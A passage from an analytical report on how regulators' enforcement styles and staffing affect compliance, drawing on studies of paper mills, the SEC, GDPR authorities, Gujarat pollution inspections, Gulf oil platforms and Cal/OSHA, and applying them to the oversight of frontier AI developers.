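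Studies of house building give more support to advice. *Compliance Motivations* found that a sense of obligation, as well as fear of penalties, was an important reason builders followed building codes. May therefore recommends in *Regulatory Implementation* that inspectors help builders comply. However, inspectors who use their own judgement may treat similar cases differently. Loyens and colleagues list inconsistent decisions among the dangers of flexible enforcement, and cite a 2003 study of building inspectors' styles by Peter May and Robert Wood. If an inspector advises one builder about a fault but delays another for a week over the same fault, neither learns what the rule requires.

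Enforcement style is also difficult to measure. Loyens and colleagues refer to fieldwork in which firms found inspectors more punitive than the inspectors meant to be, so officials and firms could describe the same visit differently in surveys. An experiment can avoid this problem by varying the official's manner directly. *The (un)intended effects of street-level bureaucrats' enforcement style* reports two Dutch experiments, with 318 and 311 participants. Neither a more legalistic nor a more helpful manner changed whether people obeyed on the spot, though people were less inclined to shame a helpful official in public. Participants responded as citizens in a face-to-face encounter, and a company with a compliance department might react differently.

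The best numbers on penalties come from American paper mills. Shimshack and Ward (2005), in *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, followed 217 large mills under 23 state and federal authorities from 1988 to 1996. Mills had to report their discharges every month, so violations showed up in the records whether or not an inspector had visited. In an average month, just over 2% of mills broke a limit. They then looked at whether violations changed after a mill's regulator had fined it, sent it a formal warning or inspected it.

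After an authority fined one mill, the chance of a violation across the state fell by about 64% the next year (from 2% to about 0.7%, for example) and was still about 27% lower the year after. Mills that were not fined responded almost as strongly as the one that was. The size of the fine mattered much less, since a fine 10% larger went with only about 1% fewer violations. Formal warnings had no detectable effect, and one more inspection reduced violations far less than one more fine.

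Most comparisons of enforcement styles share a weakness, which is that officials tend to be patient with firms they trust and strict with those they don't. Scholz mentions that British factory inspectors routinely sorted firms into cooperative and uncooperative ones. If the firms treated strictly then have worse records, strictness may not be the cause. The effect on other mills is valuable evidence because those mills did not receive the fine, so their improvement is harder to explain by the kind of firm officials chose to punish.

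The mill study may overstate the effect of fines. An authority that fines a mill might also become tougher in other ways. Mills that fear a fine might hide violations, but Shimshack and Ward found no significant difference between what mills reported in months with and without an inspector present, and a false report could lead to prison.

A 1991 study of nursing homes by John Braithwaite and Toni Makkai seems to conflict with the mill results. It found almost no correlation between how well homes complied and how likely or severe they thought punishment would be, except in small subgroups. This may be because a mill manager can deliberately exceed a numerical limit to save money, while good nursing care depends on how staff behave all day, which a fine may do little to change.

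The Danish finding that coercion can backfire is easier to reconcile with the mill results. Only eight of the 23 authorities overseeing the mills issued fines for the discharges in the study. An occasional fine may work very well where firms have rarely seen one, but the mill study provides no evidence about agencies that fine constantly.

### Objections to the pyramid

The pyramid works best when the same officials deal with the same firm repeatedly. Ayres and Braithwaite accepted that a firm that cares only about profit will ignore persuasion in a single encounter, such as when customs officers deal with a foreign importer they may never see again. But they argued that punishing every minor offender would cost too much, so officials may still do better by asking for voluntary correction and saving prosecutions for serious cases.

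Hidden faults are harder to deal with, because officials cannot escalate against a violation they don't know about, and a firm that hides its faults will look cooperative. The mills' monthly reports solved much of this problem, because they covered something measurable and lying in them carried a criminal penalty. AI developers have to report to the AI Office too, but the report of an evaluation that missed a dangerous ability would look much the same as the report for a model without that ability. Ayres and Braithwaite wanted to give public interest groups a formal part in oversight, mainly to prevent capture. Such groups could also draw attention to faults that officials had missed or preferred to ignore.

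Starting with persuasion is risky where one violation could be catastrophic, because a firm's first offence brings little punishment, and that offence might be releasing a model that helps someone build a biological weapon. Ayres and Braithwaite saw a related problem with irrational firms, which no fine will deter. They thought the law must be able to stop such firms from operating, for instance by revoking a licence or moving residents out of a nursing home.

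By the same reasoning, a regulator can order a developer to withdraw a dangerous model at once and use the enforcement pyramid for earlier failures, such as a skipped test or a vague safety report. This works only if the rules cover those failures and officials can tell which skipped tests matter.

### Britain after the Hampton report

Britain went further than most countries in making this approach official policy. In 2004 the government asked the businessman Philip Hampton to review how regulators inspected firms and enforced rules. His report, published in March 2005, recommended that regulators inspect according to risk, offer firms more advice, and quickly identify and punish the few that persistently broke the rules. A statutory code of practice for regulators followed. After a further review by Richard Macrory, a 2008 Act allowed ministers to give regulators more civil sanctions, which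 filled in the middle of the pyramid.

Hampton also wanted fewer inspections, and estimated that his proposals could reduce them by up to a third, or about a million a year. In 2011 ministers announced that the Health and Safety Executive, which regulates workplace safety, would cut its planned inspections by a third. The government was also reducing public spending, so Hampton's ideas were not the only reason.

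Inspecting firms with good records less often is consistent with the pyramid, as long as someone notices when a firm stops complying. The Danish study found that more frequent inspection improved compliance, so a government that adopts persuasion but cuts inspections may lose much of the benefit. Targeting by risk also requires information about firms, and inspections are one of the main ways to get it.

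### Few firms, rich and in constant contact

Frontier AI developers will deal with the same officials for years, as Scholz's game requires, but they may not care enough about the future. Their cost of capital may be no higher than other companies', but a developer that expects its next release to decide its place in the industry may give next year's scrutiny less than half the weight of this year's lead. With the payoffs in Scholz's table, that developer would evade. Officials would then need a sanction that takes effect immediately, such as delaying the release.

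Wealthy companies can absorb fines more easily, but the mills reacted much more to being fined than to the size of the fine, which suggests that a fine works partly by showing that the regulator is serious. With only five developers, all of them would hear about a public fine the same day, but a private rebuke to one would teach the others nothing.

The mills did not respond to formal warnings, which is a bad sign for an office that has so far sent only requests for information. Platforms did respond to formal steps under the Digital Services Act before any fine was imposed, but they had reason to think fines would follow.

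Constant contact also removes one reward for cooperating, because officials are unlikely to leave a frontier developer alone however well it behaves. They have to offer something else, such as quicker answers before a release or the lighter questioning that signatories of the Code of Practice already get. Any such reward makes regulatory capture easier, and the Danish farms show that organised industries can influence enforcement even when the firms are small. AI developers are much larger than those farms, and governments want their products.

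That also makes the top of the pyramid hard to use. Recalling a leading model would disrupt every business that had built on it, and the company would expect its government to object. The US Commerce Department's restriction of Anthropic's models went almost directly to the top, and it did not last. A regulator would have a better chance of making the final threat believable if it had a few usable intermediate steps and had publicly used one of them.

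## How a shortage of staff changes a regulator's style

To move up an enforcement pyramid, an agency needs people to notice that a firm has ignored a warning, gather evidence that will survive a challenge, and argue the case. Baldwin and Black (2008), in *Really responsive regulation*, interviewed staff at Britain's environment department and concluded that whether officials escalate depends not only on the firm's behavior but also on the agency's resources, the number of firms it oversees, how easily officials can see a violation, and what penalties the law allows. An agency without enough staff or legal tools may go on persuading a firm that has stopped listening, and to an outsider this looks like a preference for persuasion.

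McAllister's *Dimensions of enforcement style* (2010) adds two separate dimensions to the description of style, an agency's capacity (its staff, money and skills) and its autonomy (its freedom from pressure by politicians and firms). They are worth separating because a lack of either can produce the same behaviour. A regulator that never fines anyone may have no lawyers, or it may have plenty of lawyers and a minister who does not want to upset the industry. Hiring lawyers would change the regulator's behaviour only in the first case.

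A shortage of staff could make a regulator milder, because complaints might take up all its time, court cases might cost too much, or officials might avoid quarrels with firms whose information they need. It could also lead a regulator to punish one firm heavily as a warning to others, or to apply the same checklist to every firm. Most of the evidence comes from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices company accounts and stock markets, and from Europe's national data protection authorities, which have enforced the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), since 2018.

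### Complaints fill the working day

The data protection authorities are the closest precedent for AI oversight, since they supervise technology companies under a single European law, the GDPR, while each country pays for its own authority's staff. For *GDPR in practice* (2024), the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights interviewed 70 officials from the authorities of all 27 member states. An overwhelming majority said their workload had grown significantly under the GDPR, and they worried most about the number of complaints. By law, authorities must handle every complaint within a reasonable time, even petty or repetitive ones. Many therefore put complaints ahead of their other tasks, and some interviewees said their authority could not investigate risky uses of data on its own initiative.

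When a regulator must deal with complaints first, the investigations it starts itself get whatever time is left, so a small change in workload can have a large effect on them. Suppose an authority has 20 case officers who each work 1,000 hours a year on cases, and receives 2,000 complaints that take nine hours each. Complaints use 18,000 of its 20,000 hours, which leaves 2,000 for its own investigations. If complaints rise by 10%, only 200 hours are left, a fall of 90%. If the authority instead hires two more officers, the time left doubles to 4,000 hours.

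The interviews are limited evidence, because officials have an interest in saying that they need more money and FRA did not compare well-staffed authorities with poorly staffed ones. Interviewees also gave other reasons why investigations that authorities start themselves were difficult, such as the difficulty of assessing electronic evidence. But authorities have a legal duty to answer complaints, which explains why a shortage of staff would reduce proactive work first. An authority with the same staff and the freedom to ignore trivial complaints might well inspect more.

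A regulator that waits for complaints saves public money, because citizens do much of the detection work, and it visibly responds to what worries people. Baldwin and Black give the example of utilities regulators, which act mainly on complaints and reported incidents. But officials then look wherever short-term or random events direct them, and people complain about what they can see. Someone who keeps getting unwanted marketing emails knows about it, but few people can tell whether a company used their medical history to train a model.

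This suggests that complaints will put more pressure on the national authorities that enforce the AI Act's rules on products than on the AI Office. Many people use those products, but hardly anyone outside a frontier developer can spot a fault in its safety testing. For bodies that oversee frontier developers, the nearest equivalent to complaints is incident reports. If developers sent California's Office of Emergency Services weekly reports, the staff who read them would have less time for the companies' confidential risk assessments.

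### Cases that cost too much to fight

A regulator with few lawyers has a reason to settle even if its officials would rather go to court. Suppose it has six open cases. Settling one takes 1,000 staff hours and brings in a €4 million penalty. Fighting one takes 6,000 hours and has a 60% chance of bringing in €10 million, for an expected €6 million. With 36,000 hours, the regulator would fight all six cases for an expected €36 million rather than settle them for €24 million. With 6,000 hours, it could fight one case for an expected €6 million or settle all six for €24 million, so it would settle, even though its officials' attitude to the firms hasn't changed. The firms can make the same calculation, so they will probably offer less than €4 million.

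Bonsall, Holzman and Miller (2024), in *Wearing out the Watchdog*, studied how a heavy workload affects cases at the SEC. The SEC's workload had been hard to measure because its investigations are confidential, but a new dataset gave the opening and closing dates of its formal investigations. The researchers counted how many cases each office had open at a given time. They then looked at what happened when a company in an office's area restated its accounts, or corrected figures it had already published. A restatement is likely to attract the SEC's attention.

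*The Impact of SEC Case Backlog on Investigations* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2021) reports that an SEC office was 10.4% less likely to investigate a restatement when its backlog rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much backlogs typically vary. When a busy office did investigate, the case took longer, and the same increase in backlog made an enforcement action 19.4% less likely. These percentages are relative, so an office that would normally take action in 20 of 100 investigations would do so in about 16. When the SEC did take action, companies investigated by busier offices paid lower penalties and had to make fewer changes to how they were run.

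This is probably the clearest evidence that workload affects style, because the offices all belong to one agency and enforce the same law. But a backlog can grow because more cases arrive or cases take longer, not only because staff leave, and an office may be busy because its cases are unusually hard. The lower penalties may mean that busy offices settle for less, but busy offices might also prepare their cases less well and win less in court.

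The backlog also changed which cases the SEC chose. Busy offices were no less likely to investigate companies that had misreported their revenue or whose executives had sold a lot of shares while the accounts were wrong, both of which were official priorities. Preventing large losses was also a priority, but busy offices were less likely to investigate the restatements that had cost shareholders most, because those cases take longer.

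A backlog at the SEC also reduced private lawsuits, because shareholders were less likely to bring a class action when the SEC had not acted. Modest evidence also suggests that companies that escaped investigation at busy times later reported less reliable accounts.

Punishing firms can add to a regulator's workload. FRA's interviewees said companies and others increasingly challenged their decisions in court, and that defending those decisions took a lot of money and staff time. The AI Office could face the same burden after its first large fine.

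### Depending on firms for information

Baldwin and Black describe fisheries inspectors who had to cover a large area of sea and many landing sites, with enough money to check only a very small proportion of vessels and landings. The quota system therefore relied heavily on fishing crews to report their own catches, and they under-reported extensively. Officials could not tell how many offences they had missed, so they could not judge whether to change their methods.

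A regulator that depends on firms' reports has a reason to stay on good terms with them, but it is hard to show that this makes officials lenient. Baldwin and Black give several reasons why agencies stick to persuasion, including fear of an adverse reaction from business, a lack of information about how a firm is responding, and reluctance to escalate without evidence good enough for a prosecution. In fisheries, officials could issue a written warning only if the evidence would probably have stood up in court, so even a mild response took a good deal of work. Fishing crews also misreported their catches, so relying on firms does not guarantee honest information.

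Hiring more people does not always make a regulator less dependent on the cooperation of the organisations it oversees. In many EU countries, organisations do not have to cooperate with a data protection investigation. FRA's *Lack of resources undermine EU data protection enforcement* suggests that authorities might need the power to fine those that refuse and to investigate under cover. The AI Office can already fine model providers that refuse, but CAISSI and the UK's AI Security Institute still depend on developers' consent.

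### Looking where it is cheap to look

Researchers can also study the effect of limited resources by comparing nearby and distant firms, since distant firms cost more to investigate. SEC officials told government auditors that travel was a significant cost. Between 1991 and 2001, the number of cases opened by the SEC's enforcement division grew by 65%, while its staff grew by 27%.

Kedia and Rajgopal (2011), in *Do the SEC's Enforcement Preferences Affect Corporate Misconduct?*, studied 331 American companies that had overstated their income and announced corrections between January 1997 and June 2002. They compared the locations of these companies' headquarters with those of all public companies, across 985 counties. Of the counties with the least misreporting for their number of companies, 49% were within 100 km of a main SEC office, compared with 27% of the counties with the most. After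 controlling for differences such as economic growth and the quality of state courts, counties within 100 km had about 0.1 fewer misreporting companies on average.

Kedia and Rajgopal say this makes distant counties three and a half times as likely to produce such a correction. But their calculation divides a change per county by an average per company. The 331 companies average about 0.34 per county, so 0.1 fewer is a drop of roughly 30%, which is still large. The SEC had not opened a new office since 1954, so it could not have chosen the locations in response to misreporting in the 1990s.

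Companies within 100 km of an SEC office were also more likely to face enforcement action, but only by about 4% of the average likelihood. That seems too little to explain a 30% difference in misreporting. The rest may arise because managers near an SEC office have a better idea of what the SEC will tolerate, since they are more likely to meet its officials and to hire lawyers and accountants who used to work there.

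*It is Easy to Be Brave from a Safe Distance* (2017) offers a stronger test by examining SEC office closures. Insider trading at companies near the closed offices rose significantly compared with similar companies that the closures did not affect. The companies had not moved, so it is harder to explain the result by the kind of company that settles near a regulator.

The SEC was also more likely to act when newspapers had written a lot about a company's correction, although each extra story mattered less than the one before. Kedia and Rajgopal think that reporters save a busy regulator work by finding evidence, and that acting on a well-known case protects it from political criticism. The hacking incidents of summer 2026 offered officials both advantages, because they made headlines and the companies had already published technical accounts of what happened. A case against a developer whose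 weak safety tests had not yet led to an incident would offer neither.

### Making an example, or sending a template

A small regulator could also be unusually harsh. Jackson and Roe (2009), in *Public and private enforcement of securities laws*, point out that an agency with few staff can enforce strongly if it chooses its cases well and imposes severe penalties. This is Becker's trade-off between fines and inspectors. Baldwin and Black describe agencies whose leaders decide to "come down hard" on one kind of offence, sometimes to make up for weak inspections. They say that Britain's Financial Services Authority used this approach alongside its risk-based supervision. Under such a policy, a firm's cooperation makes no difference.

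The SEC evidence mostly points the other way, since penalties fell when offices were busy. But these are averages, and an agency could still put its best people on one famous case while the rest get less attention. That case may need more staff than several settlements, because a company facing a severe penalty will fight harder than one facing a small fine. Bonta's suit against OpenAI looks like an attempt to make an example, but he has a state justice department behind him. A new AI body with a handful of lawyers might not be able to bring such a case.

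There is less evidence on whether short-staffed regulators fall back on checklists. The data protection authorities have coped with complaints by grouping similar ones, using templates and standard replies, and automating some of the work. Most of these measures speed up replies to complainants, so they do not show that inspectors treat companies more mechanically. But Baldwin and Black note that agencies commonly measure their performance by the number of inspectors and inspections, and less often by results. An agency that needs to report more inspections with the same staff has a strong incentive to shorten each one.

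Black and Baldwin observe in *Really responsive risk-based regulation* that many regulators have chosen to concentrate on the riskiest firms, partly to manage their resources. British tax inspectors, for example, used to make routine visits to check businesses' value added tax, whatever their size or record. Later they rated businesses by how likely they were to break the rules and how much a breach would matter. Such ratings tend to overlook new kinds of risk, and the many small offenders whom nobody visits may together do a lot of harm. The ratings also take staff and information to produce, so the smallest regulators may find them hardest to use.

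A frontier AI regulator oversees few firms, but it still has to choose between broad principles and specific rules. Principles take more staff time to enforce, as Schuett and colleagues pointed out, so a shortage of staff gives officials a reason to check only whether a developer has published a safety framework, not whether the framework is any good.

### What changed when staff grew

If a shortage of staff makes regulators reactive and mild, extra staff should have the opposite effect. In April 2007 the SEC upgraded its six district offices to regional offices, giving them larger budgets, more staff and more independence. David Weber, Nina Xu and Kangkang Zhang compare companies in these offices' areas with companies elsewhere, before and after the change, in *When the SEC Watches More Closely, Do Companies Take Fewer Risks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026). The upgraded offices opened more cases,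 and companies nearby manipulated their earnings less.

Those companies also became more cautious. They cut research and development spending by 6%, according to Gies College of Business (2026), and other inventors cited their patents less often. The cuts were concentrated among companies whose managers had more reason to fear for their careers. Weber and his co-authors conclude that governments should consider this drawback of strong oversight when they decide how to staff a regulator, but they do not conclude that strong oversight is harmful. In AI, some people would regard slower research as a benefit.

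The upgrade increased the offices' capacity and autonomy at the same time, so researchers cannot tell from it which mattered more. In *Public enforcement of securities market rules*, Lohse, Pascalau and Thomann (2014) tracked the SEC's budget from just after the Second World War to 2010 and found that increases improved companies' compliance and made the SEC more active. The cause is hard to isolate here too. Kedia and Rajgopal note that the SEC's budget tends to grow after major frauds come to light, and a fraud that prompts Congress to raise the budget may also frighten other companies into behaving better.

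These studies show that a regulator does more when it has more money and people, but they give much less evidence that its style changes. Jackson and Roe report that the United States and the United Kingdom devoted similar resources to regulating securities, but American officials imposed more public sanctions while British officials concentrated on other kinds of supervision. The British and Japanese regulators relied on informal discussion and guidance. If similarly staffed regulators can enforce so differently, headcount does not determine whether they choose cooperation or deterrence, although it may limit how much of either they can do.

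Jackson and Roe's main results concern the size of stock markets, not enforcement style. They counted securities regulators' staff per million inhabitants in up to 53 countries, though most of their results use 38. Canada had almost 39 staff per million and Spain just over eight. In nearly all their tests, countries with more staff per million had larger markets, even after adjustment for wealth, the courts and the rules on private lawsuits. An influential earlier study, which measured regulators' legal powers, had found that public enforcement made little difference. Powers and resources were only loosely related. France's regulator had strong powers on paper but only about a third of the average budget relative to the size of the economy.

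Jackson and Roe think that causation runs both ways, because voters who own shares will want a well-funded regulator. They did not simply count fines and prosecutions, since a regulator might punish few firms because it is weak or because it is so well staffed that no firm dares to break the rules. The number of fines an AI regulator issues is an ambiguous measure of its style for the same reason.

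Extra staff may also fail to change a regulator's style if its workload grows too. National governments gave data protection authorities more money and staff when the GDPR took effect, but the authorities' workload also grew, and newer EU laws added tasks without adding resources. FRA reported a shortage of money and people in 2010 and 2014, and found the same shortage in 2024. The authorities had more staff but no more time per task, so they kept putting complaints first.

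### Political will and legal procedure

Politics can change enforcement much faster than hiring can. Accounting professors Patricia Dechow and Richard Sloan have tracked four decades of SEC accounting and auditing cases, and the number typically drops in the first year of a new presidential administration. According to Bloomberg Government's *SEC’s Earnings Fraud, Auditor Liability Cases Plunge Under Trump* (2025), formal orders were on course to drop by more than two thirds in 2025, the largest fall after an inauguration since the 1980s. Part of the usual decline occurs because new leaders need time to appoint division heads and set priorities. But a pattern that follows the electoral calendar is unlikely to come mainly from a shortage of staff.

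Politics and workload can also reinforce each other. Bonsall and his co-authors found that busy SEC offices were less likely to investigate companies that had recently lobbied the government. Officials with plenty of time might have investigated those companies anyway, but officials who have to drop some cases are tempted to drop the ones that could bring a call from a politician. Nobody outside the office can tell whether they did so because they lacked time or because they feared political trouble.

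Legal procedure matters just as much in data protection. The same law applies throughout the EU, yet Compliance Week's *Seven years in, GDPR faces growing challenges from AI* points to clear differences between countries in the number and total value of their fines. Ireland's authority leads the cases against many of the largest American technology companies because they have their European headquarters there. When other national authorities object to its draft decision, the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, can overrule it. In 2021 the board made the Irish authority increase a fine on WhatsApp, and the final amount was €225 million. In 2023 it ordered the authority to fine Meta over transfers of data to the United States, although the Irish draft had proposed no fine, and Meta's penalty was €1.2 billion.

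Hiring does not explain the larger fines in these two cases, even though the Irish authority's staff and fines both rose during those years. Irish officials had already investigated, and the disagreement was over the punishment. Unlike the Irish authority, the AI Office has no board above it that can order a larger fine. If the Commission chooses to be lenient with a provider, the other EU institutions can only complain.

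A government can also limit a regulator's autonomy by keeping it short of staff. A few of FRA's interviewees worried about authorities that need budget approval from a ministry that runs large databases of personal information. Such a ministry could avoid scrutiny without interfering in individual cases, by keeping the authority too small to open its own investigations, since people are unlikely to complain about a database they have never heard of. FRA recommends that governments give the authorities a separate budget line and let them decide how to spend it.

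## What happened when regulators added or lost inspectors

Governments tend to hire inspectors after a scandal, and inspectors tend to visit firms they already suspect. An industry with many inspectors may therefore have a worse record than one with few, even if its inspectors are very effective. Four studies avoid this problem because the attention firms received depended on something unrelated to their conduct: a random draw in two studies, the wind over the Gulf of Mexico in another, and an office move that most of the staff refused to make in the fourth.

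### Twice as many inspections in Gujarat

The Pollution Control Board of Gujarat, a state in western India, enforces limits on what factories release and sends inspectors to sample their air and water. In 2008 the plants in the study averaged about 1.2 inspections, and around 40% had fewer than the board's rules prescribed.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues began an experiment with the Board in August 2009, which they reported in *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018). They chose 480 of 960 plants at random and roughly doubled the inspection rate there, while the Board treated the other 480 as usual. Some of the plants were also in a separate trial of private auditors, but the extra inspections were assigned independently of that trial. The officials who decided on penalties did not know which group a plant belonged to, and the study found no sign that these officials responded differently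 to the same findings in the two groups.

Pollution fell only slightly. Plants that would have been just above the legal limit came down to just below it, and the rest changed little. By one estimate, extra inspections raised the share of pollution readings within the limit by 2.5 percentage points, from about 60%, an increase that could be due to chance. Another estimate barely met the weakest conventional threshold for statistical significance. The researchers also sent some plants a letter reminding them of the limits, but it had no significant effect, and neither did formal warnings to American paper mills. Extra inspections did not put plants out of business, since about 12% of the plants that received them closed, compared with about 13% of the others.

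Most plants had installed the equipment the Board required, and it cut pollution sharply when they used it. According to *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, the researchers' summary in Microeconomic Insights, the problem was that the Board punished only the worst polluters. The extra inspections found many more plants above the limit, or above twice the limit, but no more at five or ten times the limit. Officials had more violations to write letters about but hardly any more of the kind they punished. The researchers conclude that a typical plant would have escaped a penalty even with daily inspections.

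The experiment doubled coverage, but the chance that a found fault would lead to a sanction stayed close to zero for most plants, so their expected penalty did too. The Board's records for 2008 show that more than a third of the plants had at least one reading above the limit, but officials issued only seven or eight closure orders for every hundred plants. The researchers' figures imply that even after a reading more than five times the limit, officials let the matter drop about 70% of the time at any given stage, compared with about 85% after a reading within the limit.

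Punishing a plant also took far more work than inspecting it. In one case, an inspector visited in September 2008, and the Board ordered the plant to close four months later. The plant installed new equipment within weeks, but inspectors returned twice and apparently found it inadequate, and in May the Board ordered the plant to close again. The plant changed its production process, an inspector made a fourth visit, and the Board let it reopen in late June. A regulator that hires only inspectors will not have more people to pursue cases like this to the end.

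The experiment assigned the extra visits to plants at random. When the Board's officials chose for themselves, they visited half the plants less than once a year and might visit the plants they expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues used the experiment to build a model of how plants respond, and estimated that inspections at plants the officials chose cut pollution three times as much as the same number at random. This estimate comes from a simulation, so it is less certain than the experimental result, but it is plausible because only the worst polluters risked closure and so had much to fear from another visit.

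Shimshack and Ward's work on the US Clean Water Act suggested the opposite, that sanctions deter more when officials aim them at firms that seldom violate. US regulators could impose ordinary fines, whereas the Board mostly had to choose between sending a letter and shutting the plant. The researchers compare the Board's approach to impounding the cars of one speeding driver in a hundred, which deters only those driving at 100 miles per hour. If plants had expected a modest penalty for every violation, the random visits might have been more useful.

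### A second inspector on the platform

Federal inspectors fly by helicopter to the oil and gas platforms in the Gulf of Mexico and must visit each one at least once a year. Most go alone. When bad weather closes part of a district, inspectors who were due to fly there join colleagues going to platforms that helicopters can still reach. A platform can therefore get an extra inspector for reasons unrelated to its safety.

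Muehlenbachs, Staubli and Cohen (2016), in *The Impact of Team Inspections on Enforcement and Deterrence*, used this chance variation in scheduling to measure the effect of an extra inspector. They predicted team size from how much the wind speed differed between five weather buoys at 8 a.m. each day. They studied 2,008 annual inspections between October 2003 and September 2010 in the Lake Jackson district, where the platforms were spread widely enough for the weather to vary.

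An inspector who finds a fault can warn the company, order it to stop using one piece of equipment, or shut down the whole platform until the problem is fixed. Shutting down a large platform costs its owner more than $900,000 a day. The raw figures show how often inspectors used each sanction and how often a spill, fire, injury or other accident followed.

| Share of inspections with at least one | One inspector | Two inspectors | Three inspectors |
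|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 24.9% | 25.9% | 36.0% |
| Equipment shutdown | 19.6% | 25.0% | 33.7% |
| Platform shutdown | 1.5% | 4.3% | 10.1% |
| Accident in the following 12 months | 7.5% | 8.8% | 14.6% |

These figures can't be taken at face value. In the last row, accidents were more common after visits by larger teams, presumably because managers sent more people to platforms they were already worried about. When Muehlenbachs and colleagues considered only the differences in team size caused by wind, they still found that an extra inspector led to more sanctions and more severe ones. The extra inspector added more to the severity of the sanctions than an average inspection produced in total. A regulator could therefore impose tougher sanctions without hiring anyone by sending pairs of inspectors to fewer platforms, though the law requires a yearly visit to every platform in the Gulf.

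Two inspectors can see more than one, since on a typical visit one reads the records while the other watches the operator test the safety devices. A second inspector may also make it easier to resist pressure, because two people are harder to win over than one. Platform staff told inspectors things like "there goes my bonus", some companies offered inspectors gifts and jobs, and one inspector was negotiating for a job with a company while he was inspecting its platforms. *The Effect of Inspector Group Size and Familiarity on Enforcement and Deterrence* (Staubli 2013), an earlier version of the study, reported that inspectors who knew an operator better punished it less severely, which fits this explanation. The study cannot separate the effect of better detection from that of greater resistance to pressure.

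It is also unclear whether the tougher sanctions made platforms safer. Accidents fell sharply in the six and twelve months after a visit by a bigger team, but the estimates were so imprecise that the fall could be chance. Only about 15 of the 2,008 inspections were followed by an injury or a death within a year, which is too few for any statistical method to reveal much. The researchers think this is the most likely reason for the weak result, but they also mention that the sanctions may have been too light to change what companies did.

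The period ends a few months after the 2010 explosion on the Deepwater Horizon, a drilling rig working for BP, which caused a huge oil spill. At the time, the regulator had about 60 inspectors for almost 4,000 facilities in the Gulf. It had nearly the same number of inspectors in 1985, but the number of producing wells in water more than 1,000 feet deep had since risen from 65 to 602. According to the Society of Environmental Journalists, a review board that the Interior Department appointed after the spill counted 55 inspectors for 3,000 facilities in the Gulf and five for 23 platforms off the West Coast. That is about 55 facilities per inspector in the Gulf and fewer than five off the West Coast. The two totals for the Gulf probably differ because one count included more kinds of installation.

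Oversight before the disaster had problems besides these ratios. Government Executive's *Federal oil rig inspectors hit for lapses preceding BP spill* (2010) describes a staff paper from the presidential commission on the spill. The paper criticised outdated training, a cosy relationship with the industry and a lack of resources. The commission's co-chairman, William Reilly, said regulators had "failed utterly to keep abreast" of deepwater technology. Twice as many inspectors with the same training might have made twice as many visits without understanding what they saw. The team study doesn't settle how much the ratios contributed to the disaster, because it covers production platforms and leaves out drilling rigs like the Deepwater Horizon.

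### Two field agents for almost 500 savings institutions

In the 1980s, regional offices supervised the thousands of US savings and loan associations, or thrifts, which took deposits and mainly lent money for housing. When the government ordered the ninth district's office to move from Little Rock, Arkansas, to Dallas, Texas, "as rapidly as possible", much of the staff quit. According to Bank Director's *When All the Examiners Left*, 37 of the 48 people in the supervision department left, and most of the 11 who stayed were junior administrators. Two field agents remained to supervise almost 500 thrifts across 550,000 square miles.

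Hiring replacements was slow. In 1986 the chairman of the national board that ran the system brought in 250 supervisors and examiners from other districts for six weeks, and examinations more than tripled. *The Effect of Bank Supervision and Examination on Risk Taking* (Kandrac and Schlusche, 2021) compared thrifts in this district with thrifts elsewhere that had to follow the same rules but still had their supervisors.

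The unsupervised thrifts made riskier loans, grew faster, and relied more on low-quality capital, meaning funds that do little to absorb losses. They were more likely to fail, and their failures cost more, partly because officials took longer to close insolvent institutions. In an earlier version of the paper, Kandrac and Schlusche reported that the extra risk-taking stopped after the examiners from other districts arrived.

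Thrifts changed their behaviour when supervision collapsed and again when it returned, and another cause is unlikely to have followed the same timetable. Kandrac and Schlusche also found none of these patterns in similar institutions under a different supervisor. A regional slump, the most obvious alternative explanation for the failures, should have hurt those institutions too.

The study is less informative about ordinary staff cuts. The department lost three quarters of its staff at once, including its chief, along with their knowledge of individual thrifts. A regulator that loses a tenth of its staff can usually drop its least useful work first. It is also uncertain whether the examinations themselves caused the recovery, because the arrival of 250 outsiders was a very public sign that federal officials had noticed the problem. Kleiman's work on swamping supports short surges of this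 kind, although the thrifts knew that permanent staff would eventually follow.

The change in enforcement style has to be inferred, since the main results concern what thrifts did rather than the sanctions they received. Officials became slower to close insolvent thrifts, which looks like leniency, but with two field agents for almost 500 institutions, this could have happened without anyone deciding to be lenient.

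### Random safety inspections in California

California's workplace safety agency, Cal/OSHA, chose some of the workplaces it inspected at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible for inspection but not selected. The study followed both groups over time, so workplaces that were already dangerous before the inspection did not bias the comparison.

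Levine (2012) told a committee of the US House of Representatives that inspected firms had 9% fewer injuries and 26% lower workers' compensation costs than a control group of uninspected firms. The researchers found no sign that inspections harmed firms' survival, sales, credit ratings, employment or wages. With about 400 firms in each group, they could have missed a small harm, but probably not a large one.

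The study measures how an inspection affects the workplace that receives it, not whether a higher chance of inspection makes other employers more careful, which is the effect that economic models of deterrence mostly address. It also cannot separate the effect of penalties from the effect of an expert pointing out a missing guard on a saw. That may not matter much to a government deciding whether to hire, since extra inspectors reach more workplaces and those workplaces become safer either way.

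The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has 5.0 inspectors for every million workers, the lowest figure in at least 45 years, and would need 191 years to inspect every workplace once. These figures come from the AFL-CIO, America's main federation of trade unions, as quoted in *Kalmanovitz Practitioner Fellow Debbie Berkowitz Quoted in AFL-CIO Report* (Georgetown's Kalmanovitz Initiative). The federation published them in April 2026, using enforcement data for the 2025 fiscal year (*AFL-CIO and OSHA Commemorate Workers Memorial Day*, Safety+Health, 2026). Unions want more inspectors, but the Labor Department's internal watchdog also reports a shortage. It counted 846 OSHA inspectors in February 2024 and 736 in June 2025, a fall of 13% (*Worker Safety Agency Lost Scores of Inspectors Under Trump 2.0*, Bloomberg Law, 2026).

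The ratio of 5.0 understates the country's coverage because it seems to divide federal inspectors by all American workers, although state agencies cover many of those workers. An earlier count in the American Society of Safety Professionals' *10 facts about the state of workplace safety in the US* combined federal and state inspectors and put the total at 1,875, or one for every 80,014 workers (about 12.5 per million). Even so, federal OSHA inspected only 40% of the workplaces that were the subject of formal complaints and 20% of those with informal ones.

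One OSHA programme targets workplaces with injury rates two to four times the national average, according to Arnold Ventures' *A randomized controlled trial of workplace health and safety inspections*. The California figures come from random inspections, and inspecting more dangerous workplaces might prevent more injuries because more occur there.

### When extra staff helped

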